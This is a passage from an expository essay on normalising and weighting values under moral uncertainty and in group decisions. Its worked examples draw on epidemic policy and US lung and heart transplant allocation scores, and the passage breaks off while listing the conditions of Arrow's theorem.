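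Armstrong worked on the problem with the three philosophers and gives his own account in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He finds max-mean the most appealing, because the mean is what a random choice would yield on average and the maximum is what the best choice would yield. He has also described the gap between them as the value of discovering your own utility function if you did not know it. Suppose an official cares only about lives but does not know this. If she picks a plan at random, she saves 35 people on average, while the best plan saves 100, so learning what she cares about is worth 65 lives. If she cares only about freedom, learning that turns an even chance of free movement into a certainty. Max-mean gives the two discoveries equal value, so an even chance of free movement is worth 65 lives and the certainty of it is worth 130.

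This gives max-mean a clear meaning, but that meaning concerns the benefit of choosing well from a particular list. When most options already do well on a value, a good choice raises the score only a little, so max-mean enlarges that value's scores to compensate.

### Equal say

Sen and Sepielli thought the choice among such methods was arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply with the principle of equal say, which holds that moral theories someone finds equally likely should have equal influence over her decisions. They use average and total utilitarianism to show how a common scale can violate this principle. If the two theories are scaled to have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines nearly every real choice about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people, and billions exist. If they are scaled to have equal stakes in a world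 with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines nearly every choice instead. Both results hold even if the person thinks the other theory much more likely.

The three philosophers test the methods on four patterns of scores. A top-heavy theory rates most options near its best score and a few as terrible, and a bottom-heavy theory does the reverse. A bipolar theory divides options into two classes, for example by whether they violate someone's rights. An outlier theory puts most options close together, with a few extremely good and a few extremely bad. For ten options scored from 0 to 10, the table shows the gap between the best and worst options after normalisation. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

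| Method | Top-heavy: nine at 10, one at 0 | Bottom-heavy: one at 10, nine at 0 | Bipolar: five at 10, five at 0 | Outlier: one at 10, eight at 5, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-min | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Deviation from the median | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean absolute difference | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

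The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, so giving them equal say seems to require the same gap between the best and worst options for both. Max-mean makes one gap nine times the other, and mean-min reverses the ratio. Range treats the mirror images alike, but it also gives the bipolar and outlier theories the same gap. The bipolar theory then has far more influence, because two of its options often differ by the whole gap, while two of the outlier theory's options seldom do.

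In the philosophers' example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Suppose her family has four members and each life, happy or agonised, counts as one unit. Saving them then raises the utilitarian score by 4 units out of a range of 20 billion, or 0.0000000002 of the range. Lying lowers the absolutist score by its whole range, which is a loss of 0.01 when weighted by her 1% credence. Range normalisation therefore implies that Sophie should not lie, and would still imply it if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

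Variance normalisation settles the case less easily, because the answer depends on how much the utilitarian scores vary. If half of all options break an absolutist rule, that theory's standard deviation is half its range, so lying loses two standard deviations, which the theory's weight reduces to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. If the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is 100 lives, saving the family gains 0.99 × 4/100, or about 0.04, and Sophie should lie. If it is 1,000 lives, the gain is only 0.004 and she should tell the truth. Variance normalisation therefore gives the answer most people would want only if large utilitarian stakes are rare enough among the options counted.

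Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think such cases rule out range, max-mean and mean-min but don't show which of the other three methods is best. They offer two formal arguments for variance.

### Influence as distance

We can treat each value as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the options. With the six plans in order, freedom is the point (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and lives saved is the point (30, 20, 0, 100, 40, 20). A value that scores every option the same cannot influence a choice, so we can measure a value's influence by its distance from the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal. To give the values equal influence, we rescale them until this distance is the same for each.

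The answer depends on how one measures distance.

| Distance from the uniform point | Nearest uniform score | Freedom | Lives | Lives ÷ freedom | Method it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Euclidean) | Mean | 1.22 | 77.1 | 63 | Variance |
| Sum of the differences | Median | 3 | 130 | 43 | Deviation from the median |
| Largest single difference | Midpoint of best and worst | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | Range |

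The uniform score a that minimises Σ(u(x) − a)² is the mean, so the straight-line distance is √n times the standard deviation. The paper calls the two equal, but this error is harmless because n is the same for every value. The score that minimises Σ|u(x) − a| is the median, so the distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median. The score that minimises the largest single difference is halfway between the best and worst scores, so the distance is half the range.

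The argument supports three of the methods, so the case for straight-line distance matters a great deal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that it is the only distance in its family that treats all directions in the space alike, but concede that preferring it may be a matter of mathematical taste. The official has no evident reason to share that taste, since the directions between one plan's axis and another's mean nothing to her.

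### Influence as voting power

The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election when nothing is known about how the others will vote. Let S be the overall scores that someone's present beliefs produce. Suppose she adds a tiny credence p in a theory with normalised scores T, and T scores option x higher than option y.

1. The extra credence moves x above y only if S had put y ahead by less than about p × [T(x) − T(y)].
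2. If S is completely unknown and varies smoothly, the chance of this is proportional to p × [T(x) − T(y)].
3. Averaged over all pairs of options, the theory's chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to the mean absolute difference of its scores.
4. A theory also gains more from some reversals than from others. Multiplying the chance by the gain, T(x) − T(y), gives a squared difference, and the average squared difference over all pairs is twice the variance.

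Giving each theory an equal chance of being decisive requires the mean absolute difference method, while giving each an equal expected gain requires variance normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise expected gains because, by utilitarian standards, being decisive matters much less when a pinprick is at stake than when a million deaths are. They measure the gain on the same normalised scale that determines the choice, which makes the answer unique.

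The proof needs several assumptions about ignorance. The prior beliefs must not favour any option over another, near-ties in S must be possible, and the chance that an option is available must not depend on which others are available. The last condition is doubtful for public policy, where a plan usually comes with several variants. The argument also suits a person who imagines many unknown theories better than it suits the epidemic authority. The authority has two values and already knows how each ranks the plans, so it lacks the smooth uncertainty used in step 2.

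Variance is the only method that both arguments can support, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively call it the best of the six. Armstrong, however, writes that the joint work found no method clearly superior in every way, and that range normalisation, which he calls the dumbest, has surprisingly good formal properties.

### Which options count?

One of those properties concerns duplicates. Suppose plan D comes in two versions that differ only in the colour of the notices on people's doors. Counting both as options barely changes the standard deviation for freedom, but raises the one for lives from 31.5 to 37.0. Free movement is then worth about 75 lives instead of 63, and A overtakes both versions of D, which won when it was counted once. The range stays at 100 however many copies are counted.

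In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) answer that the options need a measure, which assigns each one a size so that the sizes add up to 1. If each of the six plans has a size of 1/6, the two versions of D get 1/12 each. The standard deviations then return to their old values, and D comes first again.

This solves the problem only for someone who knows how large each option is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the credences a person would have about which options she will face before learning anything about the world. They would include every option she might ever face, partly because re-normalising for each choice can lead to cyclical choices. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer to include only the options at hand, since nobody knows how an option compares with all conceivable ones. Two of the philosophers co-wrote both works, which suggests that they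 found the question evenly balanced.

Armstrong raises a related difficulty, that irrelevant facts can change the weights under variance normalisation. Suppose an official must write instructions for two equally likely emergencies, and her choice affects only freedom in the first and only lives in the second. She then learns that in the second emergency the report on her desk will be in either black or blue ink, with equal probability. Nobody cares about the colour, but her instructions can now specify a separate plan for each. A random set of instructions therefore averages two independent choices about lives, which halves the variance of expected lives saved and leaves that of freedom unchanged. Variance normalisation then gives lives about 41% more weight. Range, max-mean and mean-min normalisation are unaffected, because maximums, minimums and means average across the two colours.

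A measure that assigned zero size to instructions that depend on ink would remove the effect, but the analyst would first have to know which facts are irrelevant. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural measure avoids implausible sensitivity to irrelevant facts. He is objecting to the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others rank below and above it, but MacAskill and his co-authors use the same measure to calculate variance.

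Under range normalisation, adding one terrible option can change how the other options rank. Suppose plan G would confine everyone and cause 200 additional deaths. Nobody would choose it over D, but including it widens the range of lives saved to 300. Free movement is then worth 300 lives, and even plan C, which saves nobody, beats D. Variance normalisation is slightly less sensitive to G and values free movement at 176 lives, which still puts C above D. An analyst who uses any of these methods should therefore remove plans that nobody would consider, and report how the ranking changes when the list of plans changes.

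Many moral theories have no best or worst option. Total utilitarianism, for instance, implies that adding happy people always makes the world better. Range normalisation can't be applied to these theories because they have no range to divide by. Variance normalisation can still work if extreme scores are rare enough, but otherwise the variance may be infinite. Suppose a score of 2 has probability 3/4, a score of 4 has probability 3/16, a score of 8 has probability 3/64, and so on. The mean is 3, but each of the infinitely many possible scores adds 3 to the average squared score, so the variance is infinite. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave the theory with no influence. The two methods based on absolute differences have an advantage over variance here because they still give finite scales.

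### When more is at stake

Suppose the epidemic were ten times as deadly and every plan saved ten times as many people. The standard deviation for lives would also be ten times as large, so variance normalisation would leave every plan's total unchanged and make free movement worth 630 lives instead of 63, even if the official had not changed her mind about freedom. The other five methods do the same. They are meant to give the same answer when someone rewrites the scores in another unit. Saving 300 people produces the same number as saving 30 and counting in tenths of a life, so a method that uses only the numbers also gives the same answer when the stakes themselves are ten times as large.

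MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue against the view that statistical normalisation reveals how moral theories really compare. Two forms of utilitarianism might agree about humans, while only the second also counts animals. If each animal is worth half a human, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals scores 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. The natural view is that both theories give the humans the same value and that the second gives the world more value overall. But if an empty world is the worst option, range normalisation shrinks the 500 to 100, so the 100 humans count for only 20 in the theory that includes animals.

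They also imagine Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist, deciding first that art has no value, then that other people's interests have none, and finally that his own happiness has none. Under statistical normalisation, each loss makes the remaining values count for more, so the total at stake stays the same until the last step, when it drops to nothing. One would expect the total to shrink with each loss.

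A defender could reply that large stakes let one theory outweigh all the others. MacAskill and his co-authors answer with an example from before the first atomic test, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have outweighed the case for the test, but nobody would have concluded that destroying the planet was less bad than it seemed. Fanaticism, in which a tiny credence in enormous stakes determines every choice, is a separate problem that also arises under uncertainty about facts.

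They recommend variance normalisation more narrowly, for cases where there is no fact about how two theories compare and so no true difference in stakes to distort. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that one might also use it to limit the influence of a high-stakes theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare. Range normalisation across people, which economists call relative utilitarianism, can distort in another way. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), it makes society's comparison of two people depend on how much a third cares about others.

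The narrower use seems right for freedom and lives too. An official who accepts any rate from 40 to 90 lives has ruled out both the 100 lives that range normalisation gives and the 130 that max-mean gives, and she has no reason to replace her judgment with either figure. The statistical methods produce an exchange rate even for someone convinced that two values share no common measure, so getting a rate from them is no evidence that the values are comparable.

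### Calibration by anchor points

An anchor point is a comparison between two values that the person already accepts. Suppose that in an earlier outbreak the official judged a confinement of the same length to be exactly worth imposing to save 50 lives, and still thinks so. The analyst can then set the scale for freedom at 1 and the scale for lives at 50. A gets 1 + 30/50 = 1.6, and D gets 100/50 = 2. The rate of 50 comes from her judgment about freedom and lives, not from the list of plans, so copies of D, an absurd plan G or a deadlier epidemic would not change it.

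For moral theories, Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, finds anchors in what the theories share. Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. One of her theories counts only pleasure, and the other counts both. Tarsney measures pleasure in "hedons" and beauty in "aesthetons", with one of each being equal in value under the second theory. If p is her credence that only pleasure matters, the expected value of an option is

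hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Suppose the probability p that only pleasure matters is 0.6, and the probability that beauty matters too is 0.4. An option with 5 hedons and 15 aesthetons is then worth 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11, more than an option with 10 hedons alone. Pleasure counts in full because both theories value it, and beauty is weighted by the probability that it matters. The calculation doesn't use the best, worst or average option as a reference point.

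An anchor can even connect theories with nothing in common. Suppose someone is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only knowledge matters, or both do. If she knows how to trade pleasure for knowledge if both matter, she can use that rate to compare the other two theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a man, Abel, who reasons this way about pleasure and achievement, and they see nothing irrational in it. In their example, the most achievement available is worth twice as much as the most pleasure available, but range normalisation would make the two equal.

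Tarsney claims only that such comparisons are sometimes possible. The theories must attach the same value to what they share, and they may not if they disagree about what value is. Suppose Clara believes in the pleasure-only theory because she thinks pleasure is good whatever anyone's attitude to it. She might believe in the other theory only if she assumes that value consists in what people happen to care about. A hedon could then be worth different amounts under the two theories, and pleasure could no longer be used to put them on a common scale.

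Anchors can also contradict each other. Suppose utilitarianism adds up people's years of life, and a version of prioritarianism adds up the square root of each person's years. Both imply that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so such a case could anchor a common scale, but the exchange rate would depend on the age chosen. If a person aged 16 would live nine more years, the utilitarian gain from saving them is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If a person aged 64 would live nine more years, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, rounding more coarsely, get 18). The rates differ because this version of prioritarianism gives an extra year less value the more years a person has had.

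When an official's anchors disagree, an analyst can look for the same cause. Suppose she treated confinement as equivalent to 50 lives in one outbreak and 90 in another. If the second confinement lasted longer, freedom needs a finer score than 0 or 1. If the two cases were alike in every respect that matters to her, her rate is a range from 50 to 90 lives.

A badly placed anchor can also let one theory dominate again. The philosopher Brian Hedden equates a unit of total wellbeing with a unit of average wellbeing, then considers a policy that halves average happiness to quadruple the population from 6 billion to 24 billion. The total rises by 6 billion people's present happiness, while the average falls by half of one person's. Someone who uses this anchor should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. The two theories agree about a world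 with one inhabitant, but that is a poor reason to compare them this way, and the example shows why anchors should be close to the decision at hand.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests using money as a general anchor, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to every theory. This avoids basing real choices on utopias and catastrophes that will never occur. For theories indifferent to money, the commenter would use a broad basket of resources. But the commenter also noted that if the weights respond to spending, a theory whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the money spent on it can end up with nothing. Each dollar matters more to that theory as its budget shrinks, so keeping the value of a dollar equal requires reducing the theory's weight, which shrinks its budget further.

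Economists have looked for such an outside yardstick for a long time. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, give an exact account of what it would have to do. They consider ways of changing a situation x that amount to adding t units of some good, which may be an ordinary commodity or an abstract one. Writing φₜ(x) for the changed situation, the good is a common unit for several people's utilities if, for each person's utility function u,

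u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

wherever the change is possible. If everyone's utility is the amount of money they have plus some function of their other goods, and the change gives each person t more dollars, then dollars meet the condition. Not every set of utility functions has a common unit. For example, two functions that rank everything identically have none if one is a curved transformation of the other.

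Some sets have many common units, and Caradonna and Raines show that different units generally lead to different social rankings. The same is true of freedom and lives. If freedom comes in degrees, then for any number k, we can divide the lives score by k, and adding t units of freedom and k × t lives will raise both scores by the same amount. Each exchange rate therefore has its own common unit, and the official can choose one only by using a comparison they already accept.

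## Setting and eliciting the weights

A weight has meaning only relative to its scale, so asking "How important is this value?" cannot determine it. A better question is how much a swing in one value, from its worst level to its best, is worth compared with a swing from worst to best in another.

American rules for donated lungs show how much the range matters. Until 2023, these rules sorted patients into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranked the patients within each class by a medical score. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) looked for the weighted sum that best reproduced 6,466 of these rankings for adult donors. In their formula, a point on the medical score adds 0.040 and a nautical mile subtracts 0.007. They measured a factor's importance by its swing,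 the difference in the sum between the factor's best and worst levels. The last column below gives the swings for patients who all live within 500 nautical miles.

| Factor | Full swing | Share of all swings | Share if distances stop at 500 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30.9 | 81% | 32% |
| Medical priority | 3.8 | 10% | 35% |
| Blood type match | 2.0 | 5% | 18% |
| Age | 1.6 | 4% | 15% |

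Distance gets a weight of 81% because one patient was 4,415 miles from the donor. With a shorter range of distances, its weight falls below that of medical priority, but in both columns 25 points on the medical score still make up for 143 miles.

### Four ways of asking

Swing weighting starts from an imaginary plan that is worst on every value, which in the epidemic case means confinement with nobody saved. The official says which value she would first raise to its best level. Suppose she picks lives, so that the number saved rises from 0 to 100. That swing gets 100 points, and she then decides how many points the change from confinement to free movement deserves. If she says 70, the weights after range normalisation are 100/170, or 0.59, for lives and 0.41 for freedom, so free movement is worth 70 lives. But she has to invent this ratio, and the procedure doesn't test whether she would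 act on it.

Trade-off questions allow an analyst to infer the ratio of the weights from choices. The analyst asks an official to compare free movement with nobody saved to confinement with some number of lives saved, and varies the number until the official finds the two equally good. This fixes the exchange rate without asking how important each value is. But it takes longer, one careless answer can distort the weights, and an official who accepts any rate from 40 to 90 lives has no single point of indifference. The answer may also depend on whether the official chooses between two plans or fills in a missing number, since changing how people are asked to respond can reverse their moral judgments.

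Rank-based weights ask only for the order of the swings. One common formula gives the value ranked i out of n a weight of

(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

With two values, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the official ranks the swing in lives first, free movement is worth 33 lives, and if she ranks freedom first, it is worth 300. Another formula, which makes the weights proportional to 2 and 1, gives 50 and 200 lives. The results differ because a ranking doesn't include how strong each preference is, so the size of the gap between the weights depends on the formula.

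In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person compares values two at a time. For each pair, she says which matters more and by what ratio, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose she says that lives matter twice as much as freedom, freedom three times as much as schooling, and lives four times as much as schooling. Her first two answers imply that lives matter six times as much as schooling, not four, so the weights have to be a compromise. With three values, AHP multiplies each value's ratios to the other two, takes the cube root and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives lives a weight of 0.56, freedom 0.32 and schooling 0.12.

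In AHP, people usually judge importance without a stated range. The scale also stops at 9, so someone who rates one value 5 times as important as a second, and the second 5 times as important as a third, cannot give the implied ratio of 25 between the first and third. When the original version is also used to score the options, it divides each score by the total for all options. With equal weights, plans A and D then tie at 0.476. Adding an exact copy of either plan puts the other ahead.

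### Changing ranges and splitting values

People adjust their weights too little when the ranges of the attributes change, as Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in a 1993 experiment. Suppose an official gives lives and freedom equal weight when the best plan saves 100 people, so that free movement is worth 100 lives. Then plan D becomes unavailable, and the best remaining plan saves 40. If she keeps the weights equal, free movement is now worth only 40 lives. To keep valuing it at 100 lives, she would have to give freedom two and a half times the weight of lives.

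Splitting a value into parts causes another error. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people give a value more total weight when they see it in greater detail. Suppose someone spreads her points evenly between freedom of movement and one other value, so that each gets 50% of the weight. If the questionnaire replaces freedom of movement with travel, family visits and going to work, and she still spreads her points evenly, those three parts will get 75%. The analyst can instead ask her to weight the swing on freedom as a whole, then divide that weight among the parts. If this gives a different total from weighting the parts separately, she should see both totals before settling on one.

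### The lung score used from 2005 to 2023

The medical score in the old rules was itself a weighted sum. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give the formula as

score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1,095

where P is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the year after a transplant, and W is the number in a year on the waiting list without one. Both lie between 0 and 365, so P − 2W runs from −730 to 365. Adding 730 and dividing by 1,095 is therefore range normalisation, using the possible range and not the range among actual patients.

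A patient with P = 300 and W = 100 scores 100 × 830/1,095, or 75.8, and so does a patient with P = 360 and W = 130. The second patient can expect to live 30 days longer without a transplant, which lowers the score by as much as the 60 extra days after a transplant raise it. A transplant would add 230 days to the second patient's life and 200 to the first's, so a score that counted only days gained would rank the second patient higher.

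The formula gives urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, but in practice urgency probably had more than twice the influence. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the official briefing on the next system, report that 90% of patients were expected to survive the first year. The survival term, P, therefore did little to separate them. Scores for other organs reflected different priorities. The liver score is designed to reduce deaths on the waiting list, while one of the kidney scores favours patients with long expected survival (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*).

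### The composite score that replaced it

In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules, replaced the classes with one score out of 100. Its board changed the weights in November 2025.

| Attribute | Weight in 2023 | Weight after the 2025 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival on the waiting list) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
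| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor | 10 | 15 |

To set the 2023 weights, the network's lung committee started with an AHP exercise that 196 patients, professionals and members of the public completed. According to Miller and Alcorn, the answers supported about 25% each for urgency and later survival, 20% for children, 12% for living donors, 10% for closeness and about 40% for the three biological attributes together. These shares add up to more than 130%, so they cannot all describe one set of weights. If participants judged the three biological attributes separately, splitting them may also have inflated the 40% figure. The committee gave these attributes a total weight of 15%.

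The committee then simulated different weights. Under the old rules, the simulation showed 435 deaths on the waiting list and a median distance of 195 nautical miles between donor and recipient. The weights the committee chose gave 260 deaths and 353 miles. Doubling the weight on closeness to 20%, with urgency and later survival at 20% each, gave 280 deaths and 236 miles. Committee members could therefore weigh 20 more deaths against 117 fewer miles, which is much clearer than comparing a 10% weight on closeness with a 20% weight. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival reduced waiting-list deaths further, to 231, but equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant.

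Their reasons for giving living donors less weight than the exercise suggested were weaker. They said that a 12% weight would mean lowering another weight, and that such patients are extremely rare. But if all the other weights shrink in proportion, the trade-offs among them stay the same, and the rarer these patients are, the less a large weight for them disadvantages everyone else. Even so, 5% may have been enough. Fewer than ten prior donors joined the list under the new system, and all received lungs, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*.

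### The steep urgency scale

Equal weights for urgency and later survival do not make a day of one worth a day of the other. Survival after the transplant earns points at a constant rate, up to 25 for five years. The formula for urgency, which appears in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), was originally

points = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24

The last column of the table shows how many extra days of survival after transplant make up for one extra day of expected survival without it.

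| Expected days without a transplant (W) | Urgency points | Days after transplant that offset one day of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 17 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 7 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 365 | 0 | 0.7 |

The old score had a fixed rate of 2. Miller and Alcorn defend the curve as fair because one lost day takes away a quarter of the remaining chances of a patient who can wait four days, but only a hundredth of those of a patient who can wait a hundred. Shin and colleagues warn that such a steep scale might favour people too ill to benefit. They add that, in its two-year monitoring, the network found similar short-term survival after transplant before and after the change, and no clear increase in deaths or removals among the sickest.

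### How patients with blood type O lost out

Blood type had a weight of 5, but no patient could get 5 points for it. The scale awarded

points = 5 × (100^q − 1) / 99

where q is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out. Patients with type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors, so q was 0.50 and they got 0.455 points. Patients with type AB, who can accept any donor, got 0. For someone expected to live 100 days without a transplant, the advantage of 0.455 points was equivalent to about five days of urgency. The full 5 points would have gone only to a patient whose blood type ruled out every donor, and no such blood type exists.

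The old rules had generally put patients with the donor's own blood type first. The new score removed that priority, and type O lungs, which suit patients of every type, went more often to patients with other blood types. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, reports that type O patients received 45.8% of transplants in the three months before the change and 35.4% in the three months after, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The committee had considered giving type O patients more weight but decided against it because its simulation, which let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, predicted that they would receive more transplants.

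The correction divided each q by 0.50, the largest value that occurs, and used a gentler curve with a base of 25. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) lists the new points, in force from 27 September, as 5 for type O, 2.2382 for B, 0.3032 for A and 0 for AB. The weight stayed at 5, but the swing from AB to O became eleven times as large. For a patient with 100 expected days, that swing was equivalent to about 43 days of urgency.

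Estimates of the harm differ. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the network counted roughly 35 lost transplants for type O patients in the first three months and did not raise the figure in its six-month report. It also reports that a University of Colorado team calculated that these patients had lost 138 transplants because of the error. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) estimates that type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants under the corrected scale, and that about five fewer of them would have died.

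In the first three months after the correction, transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6%, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, and the median distance reached 417 nautical miles. In the first year of the composite score, OPTN (2024) reports that the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, while deaths and removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17. These figures compare one year with the year before, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

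### A small change in weight and a large change in scale

In 2025 the board voted to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% because organisations were increasingly offering lungs to patients out of the official order. It hoped that shorter distances would simplify the process. It reduced every other weight by the same proportion, about 5.6%, so the trade-offs among the other attributes did not change.

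The board also replaced the distance scale, which matters more than the change in weight. Under OPTN's published formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 1.25 points less than one 400 miles away. The difference is now 9 points, about seven times as large, although the weight rose only by half. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board acted without prior public comment and against the unanimous view of the lung committee's medical experts. The emergency rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

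### Asking about results: a study of heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to the kind of question used in the AHP exercise. Participants saw two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and chose which was more important for ranking patients if all else was equal. To answer well, a participant would have to predict how extra points for blood type would affect the whole system. Zilberstein and colleagues propose asking people which results they want and letting a computer find the policy.

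Each question compares two sets of yearly results for heart transplantation. One option might gain 9.7 years of life per donor and move hearts 854 miles on average, while the other gains 10.4 years and moves them 805 miles. Participants choose one or answer "too close to call". If someone prefers one option, the program rules out every set of weights that gives the other a higher total, with a small allowance for error. It picks questions that cut through the middle of the remaining range of weights. After up to 30 questions, it switches if necessary to a slower method that is guaranteed to reach the required accuracy, provided the answers are consistent.

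The researchers recruited participants from academic communities. The 26 who finished answered 40 questions on average. The weights apply to outcomes scaled from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
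| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Miles per donor | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each participant then answered ten new questions. Their own fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% without the "too close to call" responses. Most of the errors were in close comparisons. For the 13 people who had explained their choices in words, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers, while language models that also read the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. A weighted sum therefore described these people fairly well, although they differed widely. This group of academics may not share the priorities of patients.

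In a simulation of April to December 2019, the existing heart allocation rules achieved 66% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, and a policy optimised for the average weights achieved 95%. But a simple rule that always chose the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without the other five weights, which mainly added fairness. The transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients was 66.2% under the optimised policy, compared with 60.8% under the simple rule.

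Questions about results also depend on someone being able to predict those results. The lung committee did look at simulated outcomes, but the simulation contained the error about type O.

### Can money stand in for preferences?

Trade-off questions can use any unit, including money. Wolfert argues that money cannot validly serve as the common unit, because cost, one consideration among several, then becomes the unit in which all the others must be expressed. An increase from €10 million to €11 million may also matter more to someone than one from €100 million to €101 million, and a euro may matter more to one person than to another. Replacing euros with points from 0 to 100 does not help, because a shared range does not make a point of safety worth as much as a point of cost.

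Measuring values in money does not distort the comparison for one person whose rates of exchange are steady. Suppose the official would spend up to €1 million to save a life and up to €65 million to preserve free movement. Plan A is then worth €95 million and plan D €100 million, so D ranks higher, as it would if she had valued free movement directly at 65 lives. If her rates change with the amounts involved, a curved scale can represent that.

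Wolfert's objection is much stronger when the analyst adds up money across people. Suppose two people earn €20,000 and €200,000 a year, and each would give up a tenth of that to avoid confinement. Adding these amounts treats the second person's freedom as worth ten times the first's, although both would give up the same share of their income.

Wolfert instead recommends scoring each person's preferences, converting the scores to z-scores and adding them up with weights. Wolfert also requires that the same preferences always lead to the same choice, whatever numbers represent them. This method can violate that requirement if the z-scores are calculated from the list of options. Such z-scores are a form of variance normalisation, under which adding a second copy of plan D to the list put A first, although nobody's preferences had changed. The analyst could prevent this by asking the person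 what a swing of one standard deviation on each value is worth, and adjusting the weights whenever the list changes. But the person's own trade-offs would then determine the result, and a scale in euros that used the same trade-offs would rank the plans in the same order.

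## Combining the values of many people

A health authority answers to many people, and even if each has a settled ranking of the plans, the rankings may not combine into one. Suppose three officials rank plan A (free movement, 30 lives saved), plan D (confinement, 100 lives saved) and plan L (partial lockdown, people half as free, 62 lives saved).

| Official | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
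| 1 | A | L | D |
| 2 | L | D | A |
| 3 | D | A | L |

By two votes to one, A beats L, L beats D, and D beats A. Each official's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The order of voting determines the outcome. If the officials first choose between A and L and then compare the winner with D, they end up with D. Starting with L and D leads to A, and starting with D and A leads to L. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

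### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into a social ranking.

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
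- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.

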